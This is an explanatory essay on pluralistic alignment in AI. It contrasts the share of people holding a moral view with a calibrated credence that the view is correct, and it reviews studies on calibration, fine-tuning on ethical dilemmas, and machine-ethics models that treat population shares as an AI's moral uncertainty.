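# Matching the spread of human opinion and calibrated moral uncertainty in AI

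## What are opinion shares, moral credences and the three kinds of pluralism?

Alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in line with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the branch that asks how an AI model should behave when its users disagree. Most of this work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a prompt. Users ask these models moral questions that people have argued over for centuries. One proposal is that a model should give each answer to such questions about as often as people in some chosen population do, so that an answer favoured by a third of the population would appear in about a third of the model's replies.

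*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* describes such a model as "well-calibrated" to the population. Elsewhere in statistics, calibration is a property of confidence, so a reader could easily conclude that a model which reproduces human disagreement also has the right amount of doubt about moral questions. Whether it does depends on how the number of people who hold a moral view relates to how likely that view is to be correct.

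### Why researchers stopped averaging disagreement away

Machine learning usually starts from the assumption that each task has one true answer, as *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes. This works well for sorting photographs of cats and dogs. If nine people label a picture "cat" and a tenth labels it "dog", the tenth probably hit the wrong key, so a developer can treat that label as noise and use the majority's.

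Developers carried the same habit into chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's replies. Developers fit a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *Position*, a research agenda for pluralistic alignment, that this method aims at an "average" human preference and so treats variation between people as noise.

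Suppose 100 people compare two replies about a contested practice, one that accepts it and one that condemns it, and 60 prefer the accepting reply. The reward model scores that reply a little higher. If developers train the chatbot purely to maximise the score, it gives the accepting reply every time, to everyone. It would do the same had the vote gone 95 to 5. (Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which softens the effect.)

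The 40 dissenters meant their answers, though, and Sorensen and colleagues give several reasons for representing the dissenters' view. Users with different values need models that can adapt to them, exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and many modern societies value the acceptance of competing perspectives for its own sake. They also report early evidence that standard alignment training moves models' answers further from the spread of human answers. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, allow that a single aggregate can be useful when a system must choose one action. But they argue that finding one broadly acceptable reply is a different task from representing which preferences people have and how common each one is.

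### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism: distributional, Overton and steerable. Wu and Bodhwani use the same three in their review of 70 works and illustrate each with the same made-up question about car-free streets. A moral question can illustrate them too. In an invented survey of 100 people, 60 say eating factory-farmed meat is not wrong and 40 say it is. An answer's opinion share, or prevalence, is the fraction of a stated population that gives that answer, so the opinion shares here are 0.6 for "not wrong" and 0.4 for "wrong". The 100 people are the reference population, meaning the people whose answers set the target for the model.

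A model is distributionally pluralistic when the probability that it gives each answer to a question roughly equals the probability that a person from the reference population gives that answer. The natural way to achieve this is to sample one answer at random with set probabilities. Each time somebody asks about factory-farmed meat, the model replies "not wrong" with probability 0.6 and "wrong" with probability 0.4. After 100 people have asked, about 60 have read the first answer and about 40 the second, but none of them has seen the split. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) criticizes how researchers measure pluralism in general, because the spread of outputs across all users is not what any one user experiences.

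Population match is the agreement between a model's answer frequencies and the opinion shares. Wu and Bodhwani use a simple measure of the mismatch called total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of numbers. A model that always answers "not wrong" has a gap of 0.4 on each answer, so its distance is 0.4. The sampling model's distance is 0.

Sorensen and colleagues intended distributional pluralism for uses such as simulating a population or testing a survey before real people take it. A pollster doing this wants 0.6 and 0.4 whichever side is right about meat. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) accordingly classes the approach as descriptive. Sorensen and colleagues also list its drawbacks. A model that follows it often gives common opinions even when they are harmful, somebody has to choose the population, and many open-ended questions have no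 frequency data. They add that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers together, with reasonableness judged by evidence or substantial public support. Asked about factory-farmed meat, it would explain that many people see nothing wrong in eating it and why, and that many others think it wrong because of what the animals go through. The reply need not mention the 60–40 split, and it could stay the same if a survey found a split of 75 to 25. Because the reply needs room for more than one view, the approach does not suit questions that call for a one-word answer. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that Overton pluralism may conflict with distributional pluralism. The two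 do conflict in this example, because a model cannot give every asker both views and also give each asker a single view drawn at random.

Steerable pluralism means that the model answers faithfully from whichever perspective the user specifies. If a user asks for the view of someone who counts an animal's suffering as heavily as a person's, the answer would very likely be "wrong". If a user asks for the view of someone who thinks animals have no moral standing, it would be "not wrong". Neither answer depends on the survey counts, but they matter if the user asks the model to speak for a whole group. Sorensen and colleagues observe that an ethical framework may leave only one faithful answer to a hard question, while a population may still be divided over it. "Answer as one of the 100 respondents" specifies a population, so both answers remain open.

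Researchers have studied Overton pluralism less than the other two kinds. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that name both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people to compare with. Sorted by kind and group, with some papers counted more than once, these give 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. Much of this literature measures how far models are from human opinion. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, few papers try to align a model's answers with a distribution of human values.

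### Credence, moral uncertainty and calibration

An opinion share describes a group of people, while a credence is one person's degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that a claim is correct. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Most philosophers who work with credences hold that if exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, a person's credences in them should add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates one argument for this with a bet. A woman has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, and she will pay for a bet in proportion to her confidence. She spends 75 dollars on a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the claim is true, and 30 dollars on one that pays 100 dollars if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 5 dollars either way.

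Opinion shares add up to 1 as well, for a duller reason: each respondent gave exactly one answer.

Moral uncertainty is a person's uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are correct, expressed as credences. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) distinguish it from uncertainty about facts with the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on eating out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows every relevant fact about the nets, but she doesn't know whether she is obliged to give the money away because she doesn't know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. MacAskill and colleagues write a credence in a moral theory as a number between 0 and 1, but do not assume that real people's credences are that precise.

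Diet is a standard example of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that what a morally serious person eats may depend on how she handles her uncertainty about the moral status of animals. MacAskill and colleagues describe a diner, Jane, who finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value but also finds the opposite view plausible. In the invented survey, Jane would presumably answer "not wrong" and be counted among the 60, and the result would not show her doubt.

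In a population of people like Jane, the opinion share can be far from the average credence. Suppose each of the 60 people who answer "not wrong" is barely persuaded, with a credence of 0.55 in "not wrong", while each of the other 40 is nearly certain that eating the meat is wrong, with a credence of only 0.05 in "not wrong". The average credence in "not wrong" is then 0.35, while the opinion share is still 0.6.

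A person is well calibrated if the claims she holds with confidence p turn out correct a fraction p of the time. The textbook example is weather forecasting, which Dawid (1982) uses throughout *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which he announced a 30% probability of rain, and the same holds for his other figures. Dawid cites evidence from Murphy and Winkler that experienced forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated. People in general do much worse. In research that MacAskill and colleagues cite, subjects who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time.

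Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Dawid notes that where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts would not help anyone choose a dry day. Calibration can be tested here only because by the next evening it has either rained or stayed dry.

### The share who say "not wrong" and the chance that it is not wrong

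The survey settles one quantity exactly. The chance that a randomly chosen respondent says "not wrong" is 60 in 100, or 0.6. The chance that eating factory-farmed meat is not wrong is a different quantity, and the word "chance" needs some care there. MacAskill and colleagues take fundamental moral truths to be necessary, which means that they could not have been otherwise, so no process like a lottery or a weather system is at work. "Chance" in this use has to mean a credence. Specifically, it means the credence that the evidence and arguments support, which may differ from the one that a given person happens to have. (Some philosophers, the non-cognitivists, deny that moral judgements are beliefs in the ordinary sense, and they struggle to say what such a credence would be. MacAskill and colleagues count that as a problem for non-cognitivism.)

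Opinion shares and moral credences can change independently. If an advertising campaign by meat producers won over 20 of the 40 objectors with catchy music, the opinion share of "not wrong" would rise to 0.8, but nobody would have learned anything about pigs or ethics. Strong new evidence about how much the animals suffer would give a careful person reason to revise her credence before anyone repeated the survey.

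The gap between an opinion share and a credence is clearest in arithmetic. If 60 of the 100 people also say 91 is a prime number, the chance that a random respondent says "prime" is 0.6. But 91 is 7 times 13, and anyone who has checked this should have a credence of practically 0 that it is prime. Ethics has no such quick check, so in the case of meat we have the 0.6 from the survey, but nobody can say what the right credence is.

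Opinion shares are easy to mistake for moral credences because both run from 0 to 1 and add up to 1. They also sound alike in English, as in "there is a 60% chance that the model answers 'not wrong'" and "the model puts the chance that it is not wrong at 60%". A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a prompt, and Sorensen and colleagues explain that training on text pushes these probabilities towards the frequencies with which people write each continuation. Researchers often read the probability of a factual answer as the model's confidence in it. When the question is whether eating meat is wrong, a probability of 0.6 on "not wrong" may reflect only how often people write that answer, but it would look the same if it were the model's credence.

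There is also a reasonable argument for linking opinion shares to moral credences. MacAskill and colleagues argue that where equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people disagree about a moral issue, very high confidence in one's own view is unreasonable. If so, someone who feels sure that eating factory-farmed meat is fine should become less sure on learning that 40 people in 100 disagree, at least if those 40 have thought about it as carefully as she has. It doesn't follow that her credence should be 0.6, the share who agree with her. MacAskill and colleagues advise being reasonably unsure, but they explicitly leave open what credences people should have in particular moral theories.

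## Is a model that matches a population calibrated about what is right?

In defining distributional pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues call a model "well-calibrated" when its answers match the spread of a population's answers. Dawid's weather forecaster, by contrast, is well calibrated when it rains on about 30% of the days he gives a 30% chance of rain. A model that puts 60% on "not wrong" only has to match the share of people who say "not wrong", so it can meet Sorensen and colleagues' definition perfectly even if the population is mistaken about a great deal.

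### Two meanings of "calibrated"

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers who build language software have used "calibrated" in two senses for years. In the forecaster's sense, a model's probability is its confidence that its prediction is correct. The usual measure of miscalibration in this sense is the expected calibration error. To compute it, a researcher sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

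On the other reading, calibration means population match, checked one question at a time.

Testing whether a model's confidence is calibrated requires an answer key. It also requires many questions, because a single answer given with confidence 0.6 is compatible with good calibration whether it is right or wrong. You can test whether a model matches a population without an answer key, and one question is enough if many people answer it.

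Common explanations of calibration are ambiguous. In one that Baan and colleagues discuss, an event to which the model gives 70% should occur 70% of the time. The "event" could be that the model's prediction is correct, or that a person chooses that label. Baan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect one set of probabilities to be calibrated in both senses. They would use the model's output probabilities for the variation between people and estimate the chance of error separately, for example with a second program trained to predict the model's mistakes. To train that program on moral questions, someone would first have to supply examples of moral mistakes.

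### What a model learns from survey answers

Squared error is a common way to score a probability. Suppose the model reports a number q for "not wrong". The penalty is (1 − q)² if the outcome is "not wrong" and q² if it is "wrong".

Let the outcome be the answer of a randomly chosen respondent, and write s for the opinion share of "not wrong". The respondent says "not wrong" with probability s and "wrong" with probability 1 − s, so the average penalty is

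s(1 − q)² + (1 − s)q².

Multiplying this out gives q² − 2sq + s, which equals (q − s)² + s(1 − s). The second term does not depend on q, so the average penalty is lowest when q = s. In the invented survey, s is 0.6, so a report of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for a report of 0.5 and 0.40 for a report of 1.

Now suppose the outcome is whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and that this question has a true answer. The lowest penalty goes to whoever reports 1 if it isn't wrong and 0 if it is. Someone who doesn't know the answer, and whose credence in "not wrong" is c, expects a penalty of c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² for reporting q. This is the earlier formula with c in place of s, so her best report is q = c. A philosopher with a credence of 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 0.3, and 0.30 if she reports the survey's 0.6.

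Suppose a survey finds that 60% of people believe 91 is prime. Because 91 is not prime, a reported probability of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.36, and a report of 0 has no error. A larger survey doesn't help, because it only gives a more accurate estimate of s, the share of people who believe the claim. With 100 respondents, that estimate could easily be off by five percentage points, and with a million it would be accurate to about a tenth of a point.

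Developers usually train language models with cross-entropy instead of squared error. The penalty is then the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer that came up, and its average is also smallest when q = s. Sorensen and colleagues rely on this when they suggest bringing a model closer to a population by training it on more of that population's text or directly on survey data. A model trained on survey answers learns s. It would learn the right c only if c happened to equal s.

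Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, trained RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text, on tweets, Reddit posts and short arguments that annotators had tagged with the moral concerns or values expressed in them, such as care, fairness or politeness. They trained one version on the majority's tags and another on the proportion of annotators who chose each tag. By total variation distance, the second version came slightly closer to the annotators on all three datasets, with a distance of 0.122 against 0.134 on the arguments, 0.103 against 0.113 on the Reddit posts and 0.117 against 0.119 on the tweets. On a different measure of distance, the majority version was slightly ahead on the posts and clearly ahead on the tweets. Falk and Lapesa call matching the annotators in this way calibration to human label variation, and they treat whether a model's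 confidence agrees with its accuracy as a separate and complementary question.

### When the two meanings coincide

A model that matches its population perfectly assigns a probability of 0.6 to every answer that 60% of people give. It is also calibrated about correctness if those answers are right 60% of the time and if the same match holds for every other share. Whether this condition is met depends only on how reliable the population is on a given set of questions.

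Suppose people split 60–40 on each of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a model matches them by giving each majority answer a probability of 0.6. If the majority is right on 60 questions, the model is perfectly calibrated on that set. If the majority is right on 90, 0.6 is much too low. If it is right on only 30, 0.6 is much too high, and the minority answer is the better bet. The survey results are the same in all three cases, so matching them doesn't guarantee calibration.

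The share of people who give an answer can be lower or higher than the probability that the answer is right. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026), a position paper on when a language model's probabilities can stand for the probabilities of events, describes a case where the share is too low. Suppose that many judges answer a question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. About 60% of them will give the right answer, but a majority of 100 such judges will be right about 97% of the time, so 0.6 is far too low a probability for a model to put on the majority's answer. Wagner and Abend add that this effect is relevant to some domains and not others. It disappears when people make the same mistake for the same reason, and the share can then be too high. If a popular film gets a date wrong, 70% of the public may give the wrong date, and asking more people won't correct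 it.

A population that splits exactly 50–50 on every yes-or-no question meets the condition whatever the truth is. One of the two answers to each question is right, so answers with an opinion share of 0.5 are right exactly half the time. A model that matches this population is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answer is right, like a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days.

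For any more interesting population, a tester would need a source of right answers other than the survey. Such a source is easy to find for questions about dates and prime numbers, but harder for moral questions.

### The dispute over annotators

Two years before they separated the two meanings, the same four researchers argued that population match should replace the usual measure, at least for some tasks. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) objected to treating the majority's label as the correct answer and testing a model's confidence against it.

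The case study was natural language inference, where people read one statement and decide whether a second statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. It used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair of statements. For the pair "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and "The woman is sewing," 35 people said the second statement was correct, 34 said it was incorrect and 31 said neither.

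Baan and colleagues then considered an "oracle" that outputs exactly the annotators' proportions for every pair. The label it gives the highest probability is always the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%. Its average confidence in that label was only about 75%, because people disagreed, so its expected calibration error was 0.25. An ordinary RoBERTa classifier with 74% accuracy had an error of 0.14, so by the standard measure it was better calibrated than a perfect copy of the human judgements. A routine correction that makes a model's probabilities less extreme cut RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03, but reduced the average distance from the annotators' proportions only from 0.26 to 0.22.

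Baan and colleagues took this as a reason to change the definition of calibration. They proposed counting any classifier that predicts the distribution of human judgements as perfectly calibrated, and measuring calibration for each item by the distance between the classifier's predicted probabilities and the annotators' proportions.

Wagner and Abend reply that this confuses the proportion of annotators who choose an answer with the probability that the answer is correct. They ask whether the Earth is flat or round, and take their figures from a 2022 survey of American adults in which 80% said round, 10% said flat and 10% were not sure. A model that matches the survey gives a flat Earth a probability of 0.1, and under the 2022 proposal it would be perfectly calibrated. Wagner and Abend say that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth 10% just because 10%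 of people believe in it. (They also object to sampling from such shares, and would have models state their probabilities in words.)

A model that learns opinions from ordinary text can misjudge what people believe, because people leave some of their beliefs unsaid. They seldom mention that a banana is yellow, for example, so models trained on text lean towards calling bananas green. Even a model that matched people's beliefs could be wrong, since those beliefs can differ from the truth.

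The oracle experiment shows that the majority's label is a poor answer key. A vote of 35 to 34 hardly makes a statement correct. But the experiment doesn't show that the proportions are a good answer key, since both come from the same votes.

But the flat Earth is a hard example for Baan and colleagues, because the planet's shape doesn't depend on what annotators think. They were writing about tasks with "no real gold label". Whether a woman at a loom is "sewing" depends on how English speakers use the word, and if they use it differently, there may be no further fact to discover. Much the same could be true of whether a joke is offensive. For labels like these, there may be no correct answer beyond people's judgements, in which case a model that reproduces the spread of those judgements misses nothing.

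Even so, the 0.35 in the loom example is a credence about what the next annotator will say, not about correctness. A model that has learned the spread should be nearly certain that about 35 people in 100 would say "correct". So if human judgement is all there is to be right about, the probabilities describe people's answers, and no doubt about correctness remains for them to express.

Baan and colleagues also accept that some votes are mistakes, and they call it an important challenge to tell real disagreement from noise, such as the answers of people who click at random. Anyone who removes those answers is relying on an idea of a wrong answer that doesn't come from counting votes. Baan and colleagues add that one population's judgements are not universally correct. By 2024 they were treating correctness and human variation as separate things to measure, as Wagner and Abend acknowledge.

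Suppose 60 people in 100 don't object to factory-farmed meat and 40 do. That split fully describes the moral question only if people's judgements settle what is right. Some people hold a view of that kind about ethics, but anyone who thinks the 40 objectors might be right despite being outnumbered can't accept it. People who argue about meat usually talk as though the other side had made a mistake.

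### Fine-tuning on ethically ambiguous cases

Researchers have already measured how well models match a population on moral questions and called it calibration. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) describe calibration as a comparison between a model's confidence and the ground truth, but they measure it against human annotators' answers.

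Their data came from a project called Scruples. One dataset, Dilemmas, has 10,000 pairs of actions, and paid online workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. The other, Anecdotes, has 32,000 real stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers asked three small open models (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama), and OpenAI's GPT-4o as a baseline, to answer "yes" or "no" in one word, and recorded the probability of each word. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the open models on part of the data and tested them on the rest.

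One pair of actions was posting amateur work to a piano forum and being angry with a boyfriend for not trusting the writer about her whereabouts. Of the annotators, 80% thought the second action was less ethical. Mistral put 95% on the first action being less ethical, Zephyr 98% and Llama 75%, while the GPT model put 99.8% on the second. Senthilkumar and colleagues write that the GPT model excelled here. It sided with the majority, but its 99.8% is almost 20 points from the annotators' 80%, a sizeable miss if the aim is to match them, so the praise makes sense only if the majority's answer is correct.

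The table gives the average losses before and after fine-tuning, where lower is better. Cross-entropy is the penalty described earlier, and the Dirichlet-multinomial loss is a related measure that accounts for the spread of votes on each item.

| Model | Dilemmas, cross-entropy | Dilemmas, Dirichlet | Anecdotes, cross-entropy | Anecdotes, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 0.732 → 0.699 | 4.70 → 3.33 | 0.697 → 0.650 | 12.94 → 8.94 |
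| Mistral | 0.709 → 0.700 | 4.51 → 3.21 | 0.670 → 0.665 | 12.50 → 8.54 |
| Llama | 0.743 → 0.684 | 3.45 → 3.29 | 0.853 → 0.601 | 10.89 → 8.23 |

Fine-tuning reduced every loss, some by about 30%, but the cross-entropy results on Dilemmas are still weak. A model that always answered 50–50 would score 0.693, assuming natural logarithms, which are standard. Zephyr and Mistral were still slightly worse than that after fine-tuning.

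The losses that fell measure distance from the votes of Reddit readers and paid online workers. Senthilkumar and colleagues acknowledge that this material covers only certain kinds of moral ambiguity and that a two-way label simplifies it. A more representative sample would fix the first problem, but the experiment still wouldn't show which action in each pair was actually worse. If the 80% were mistaken about the boyfriend, training a model to agree with them would lower its loss while making its answer worse.

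### Calibration without an answer key

Most research on the moral abilities of language models scores them against human judgements. *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, surveyed 69 such evaluations published between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 52 compared a model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of online workers or experts. Only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

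Snoswell and colleagues argue that moral ground truth is unattainable except in extreme cases, because reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. They don't think combining people's judgements solves this, because different methods of combining them give different results, there is no way to choose between the methods, and the combined judgements may contradict one another.

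Three people are enough to produce such a contradiction. Ann thinks that the suffering of pigs matters, and that if it matters then factory farming is wrong, so she concludes that it is. Ben agrees that the suffering matters but denies that this makes factory farming wrong. Carla thinks factory farming would be wrong if the suffering mattered, but that it doesn't matter. Ben and Carla both think factory farming is not wrong. Each person's views are consistent, but two of the three people think that the suffering matters, two think that if it matters then factory farming is wrong, and two think that factory farming is not wrong.

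Opinion shares avoid this problem. The shares here are two thirds, two thirds and one third, which are coherent as credences. Shares are always coherent if the same people answer every question and each person is consistent, because the shares are then an average of consistent sets of answers. So a model that matched such a population would pass a test of coherence, which is one of the few tests of credences that doesn't require knowing the right answers. But a population can be coherent and mistaken, so passing the test doesn't show that two thirds is the right credence.

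Whether moral claims can be calibrated depends on why we can't check them against correct answers. If there are moral truths that nobody can look up, it still means something to say that a model's 0.6 claims are right 60% of the time, but nobody can measure it. If one model put 0.6 on "not wrong" and another put 0.9, we couldn't count successes to find out which was better calibrated. Snoswell and colleagues say that moral questions often have no single correct answer. In those cases, 0.6 is neither well nor badly calibrated, because there is nothing for it to be the probability of.

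Testers can still check a model's calibration on moral questions with clear answers, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if people can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. The second criterion again uses popularity to decide what is correct, though only where almost everyone agrees. A sensible model is also nearly certain about such questions, so its success there is little evidence that its credences of 0.6 on contested questions are justified. Testers can also check calibration on factual claims that bear on a moral question, such as how often pigs on factory farms are injured. But a model could be well calibrated about injuries and still have no sound basis for its credence that eating the meat is wrong.

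Snoswell and colleagues argue that researchers should judge whether a model is reasonable instead of aiming for accuracy. In their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, is consistent across morally similar situations, and makes only reasonable mistakes. They defend this standard on the grounds that it helps cooperation, since people can predict and rely on such an agent even when they disagree with it.

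An advantage of these criteria is that a tester can apply them without knowing whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. A distributionally pluralistic model would do badly on at least one of them, consistency, because it answers "not wrong" to one person and "wrong" to the next who asks the same question. Both answers may still be within the acceptable range.

The four criteria cover verdicts and reasons, though, not how confident the agent should be. Two models could satisfy all four while giving firm and opposite verdicts, "wrong" and "not wrong". Researchers could add a requirement about confidence, perhaps based on MacAskill and colleagues' argument that very high confidence is unreasonable where thoughtful people disagree. That would rule out a credence of 0.99 in "not wrong", but it wouldn't help anyone choose between 0.4 and 0.7.

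## Who has used shares of opinion as a machine's moral credences?

A machine that acts under moral uncertainty needs numerical credences, which somebody has to supply. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral principles into machines, faced this problem before anyone proposed distributional pluralism. Some took these numbers directly from the spread of opinion in a population. Others still treated credence as a degree of belief but suggested a survey as one way to choose it.

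Most of them start from a method associated with MacAskill. Each moral theory gives every available act a score, its choiceworthiness, for how good or bad a choice it is. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in the theory, adds up the results for each act and picks the act with the highest total. (Whether agents should act this way is a separate dispute.)

### Sorting Dutch commuters into moral classes

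Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, imagined AI systems that make policy choices on behalf of a society. They wanted such a system to reflect moral differences between people. They thought that storing everybody's preferences separately might make it too slow for split-second decisions, and that averaging everybody into a single profile might lose minority views, so as a compromise they sorted people into a few groups.

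They used data from a 2017 experiment on a proposed national transport scheme in the Netherlands. The 99 respondents were a roughly representative sample of regular car commuters. Each version of the scheme would raise or lower vehicle tax by 300 euros a year, commuting time by 20 minutes per working day, serious traffic injuries by 100 a year and traffic deaths by five a year. The 16 versions covered every combination of these changes. Each respondent said whether they supported or opposed each version, which gave 1,584 answers.

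A choice model works backwards from such answers to the weight that people put on each attribute. It assumes that the value, or utility, of a scheme to a person is

V = β_tax × tax + β_time × time + β_inj × injuries + β_fat × deaths,

where an attribute counts as 1 if it goes up and −1 if it goes down, and each β is a weight. (There is also a constant for people's general attitude to change.) The higher a scheme's utility compared with that of leaving things as they are, the more likely the person is to support it.

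An ordinary choice model estimates one set of weights for everybody. A latent class model assumes that the population contains several classes, each with its own weights. The classes are "latent" because nobody assigns respondents to them in advance. A computer searches for the class sizes and weights that make the observed answers most likely.

Martinho and colleagues tried models with one, two, three and four classes and compared them on the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower is better, and the scores were 1,479, 1,400, 1,370 and 1,361 respectively. This favoured four classes or more, but they chose three because more would be hard to interpret and improved the fit only slightly.

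The table uses Martinho and colleagues' names for the three classes. The last column gives the weights of the one-class model, from the supplement to *Computer Says I Don't Know*. The column before it gives the average of the three classes, weighted by class size.

| | Financially-driven | Want-it-all's | Efficient | Weighted average | One-class model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class size | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.22 | | |
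| Higher tax | −2.56 | −0.97 | −1.02 | −1.20 | −0.98 |
| Longer commute | −0.12 | −0.33 | −1.72 | −0.60 | −0.52 |
| More serious injuries | −0.21 | −1.92 | −0.75 | −1.43 | −1.11 |
| More deaths | −0.56 | −1.41 | −0.36 | −1.07 | −0.79 |

The class sizes add up to 1.01 because of rounding, and they are rough estimates because they come from only 99 people. The "efficient" class came out larger than the "financially-driven" one, but the margin of error is wide enough that this is only weak evidence of a real difference.

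### How class sizes became an AI's doubt

Before introducing any data, Martinho and colleagues write a formula for choiceworthiness that uses C(t), the AI's credence in moral theory t. They then "re-conceptualize" this credence as P(t), the share of the population that adheres to the theory. This treats differences between people as uncertainty within one agent. Since 65% of the 99 commuters in their data are want-it-all's, the AI has a credence of 0.65 in the want-it-all's view.

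Their reason is mainly practical. The formula needs a value for C(t), and choice data offer a rigorous way to estimate P(t). They add that the shares lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, which they find consistent with Kyle Bogosian's earlier definition of credence as an "assignment of probabilities to various moral theories of being correct".

Shares of car brands among the same commuters would meet both conditions too. Bogosian's definition ends with the words "of being correct", and the class sizes don't measure correctness. P(t) is the probability that a commuter picked at random belongs to a class. If you saw his answers to a few of the 16 questions, you could revise that probability and might soon be nearly sure that he was a want-it-all, but you would have learned nothing about whether injuries matter more than taxes.

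Martinho and colleagues treat each set of weights as a moral theory because the trade-offs affect people's well-being. This has an odd result for the financially-driven class, since the AI then has a credence of 0.14 in a theory on which car tax matters far more than anyone's death. But the questionnaire described the tax change as applying to every car owner "including yourself", so a respondent could have supported a cheaper scheme because he wanted the money, without believing that it was morally right.

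### What the uncertain AI decided

Martinho and colleagues compared two AI systems. The "morally certain" one used the one-class weights. The "morally uncertain" one calculated each scheme's utility for each of the three classes, then averaged these utilities, weighted by class size.

For example, one scheme might lower the tax and shorten the commute but cause more injuries and deaths, while the opposite scheme is safer but slower and more expensive. The financially-driven class gives the cheap, fast scheme a utility of 1.39 and the safe one −2.43. The efficient class also prefers the cheap, fast scheme, by 2.88 to −0.40. The want-it-all class prefers the safe one, by 3.56 to −0.52. Weighted by class size, the safe scheme scores 1.88 and the other 0.48, so the uncertain AI chooses the safe scheme. The certain AI does too, by 1.33 to 0.52.

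The two systems ranked all 16 schemes in the same order. To find disagreements, Martinho and colleagues generated 5,000 random pairs of schemes with intermediate values, such as a tax rise of 150 euros. The systems chose differently in 85 pairs, or 1.7%. In the plot of those pairs, neither system scores the two schemes more than about 0.15 apart, on a scale where the original 16 schemes run from about −3 to 5.5. Martinho and colleagues describe three of the larger disagreements. In each, the certain AI favoured a scheme with a shorter commute, while the uncertain AI favoured a safe one that was slower or more expensive.

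The last two columns of the table show why the systems agreed so often. Because utility here is a weighted sum, averaging the three classes produces another set of weights. The uncertain AI behaves exactly like an AI that is certain of those weights, so you can't detect its uncertainty from its choices alone. The averaged weights are close in proportion to the certain AI's one-class weights. The uncertain AI's weight on tax is 0.84 times its weight on injuries, and the certain AI's is 0.88 times. For deaths, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.71.

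Martinho and colleagues prefer the uncertain system when the two disagree. A model with a few classes fits the commuters' answers better than one with a single set of weights, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. They think this kind of test helps a designer choose the best level of "heterogeneity (uncertainty)" for the AI. The phrase equates variation between people with doubt within the machine. But a better fit only means that the model describes commuters more accurately. Larger samples also tend to justify more classes, so an AI built this way would usually become more uncertain about morality as its designers collected more data.

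There is a good case for the method as a way to represent a society. If an AI acts for a society, it seems fair to give each group influence in proportion to its size, as a vote would. Martinho and colleagues say that the AI's uncertainty models the moral heterogeneity of "the society it represents", and they concede that their version misses subtleties in MacAskill's work. Their method may need only this idea of representation, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the want-it-all's have a 65% chance of being right.

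### Credence as support in a society

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) define credence by shares of opinion in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. In their formal framework, an agent's credence in a theory is the extent to which "a given society" advocates that theory for judging actions. In the abstract, however, they explain credence as confidence.

Szabo and colleagues give the example of a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. In the right room, a person has collapsed in plain view. In the left room, behind a closed door, there is a 50% chance that four residents are still at home. Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot can expect to save two lives, while deontology, which is about duties, requires it to rescue the person it can see. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in deontology because, according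 to Szabo and colleagues, the vast majority of its stakeholders advocate utilitarianism.

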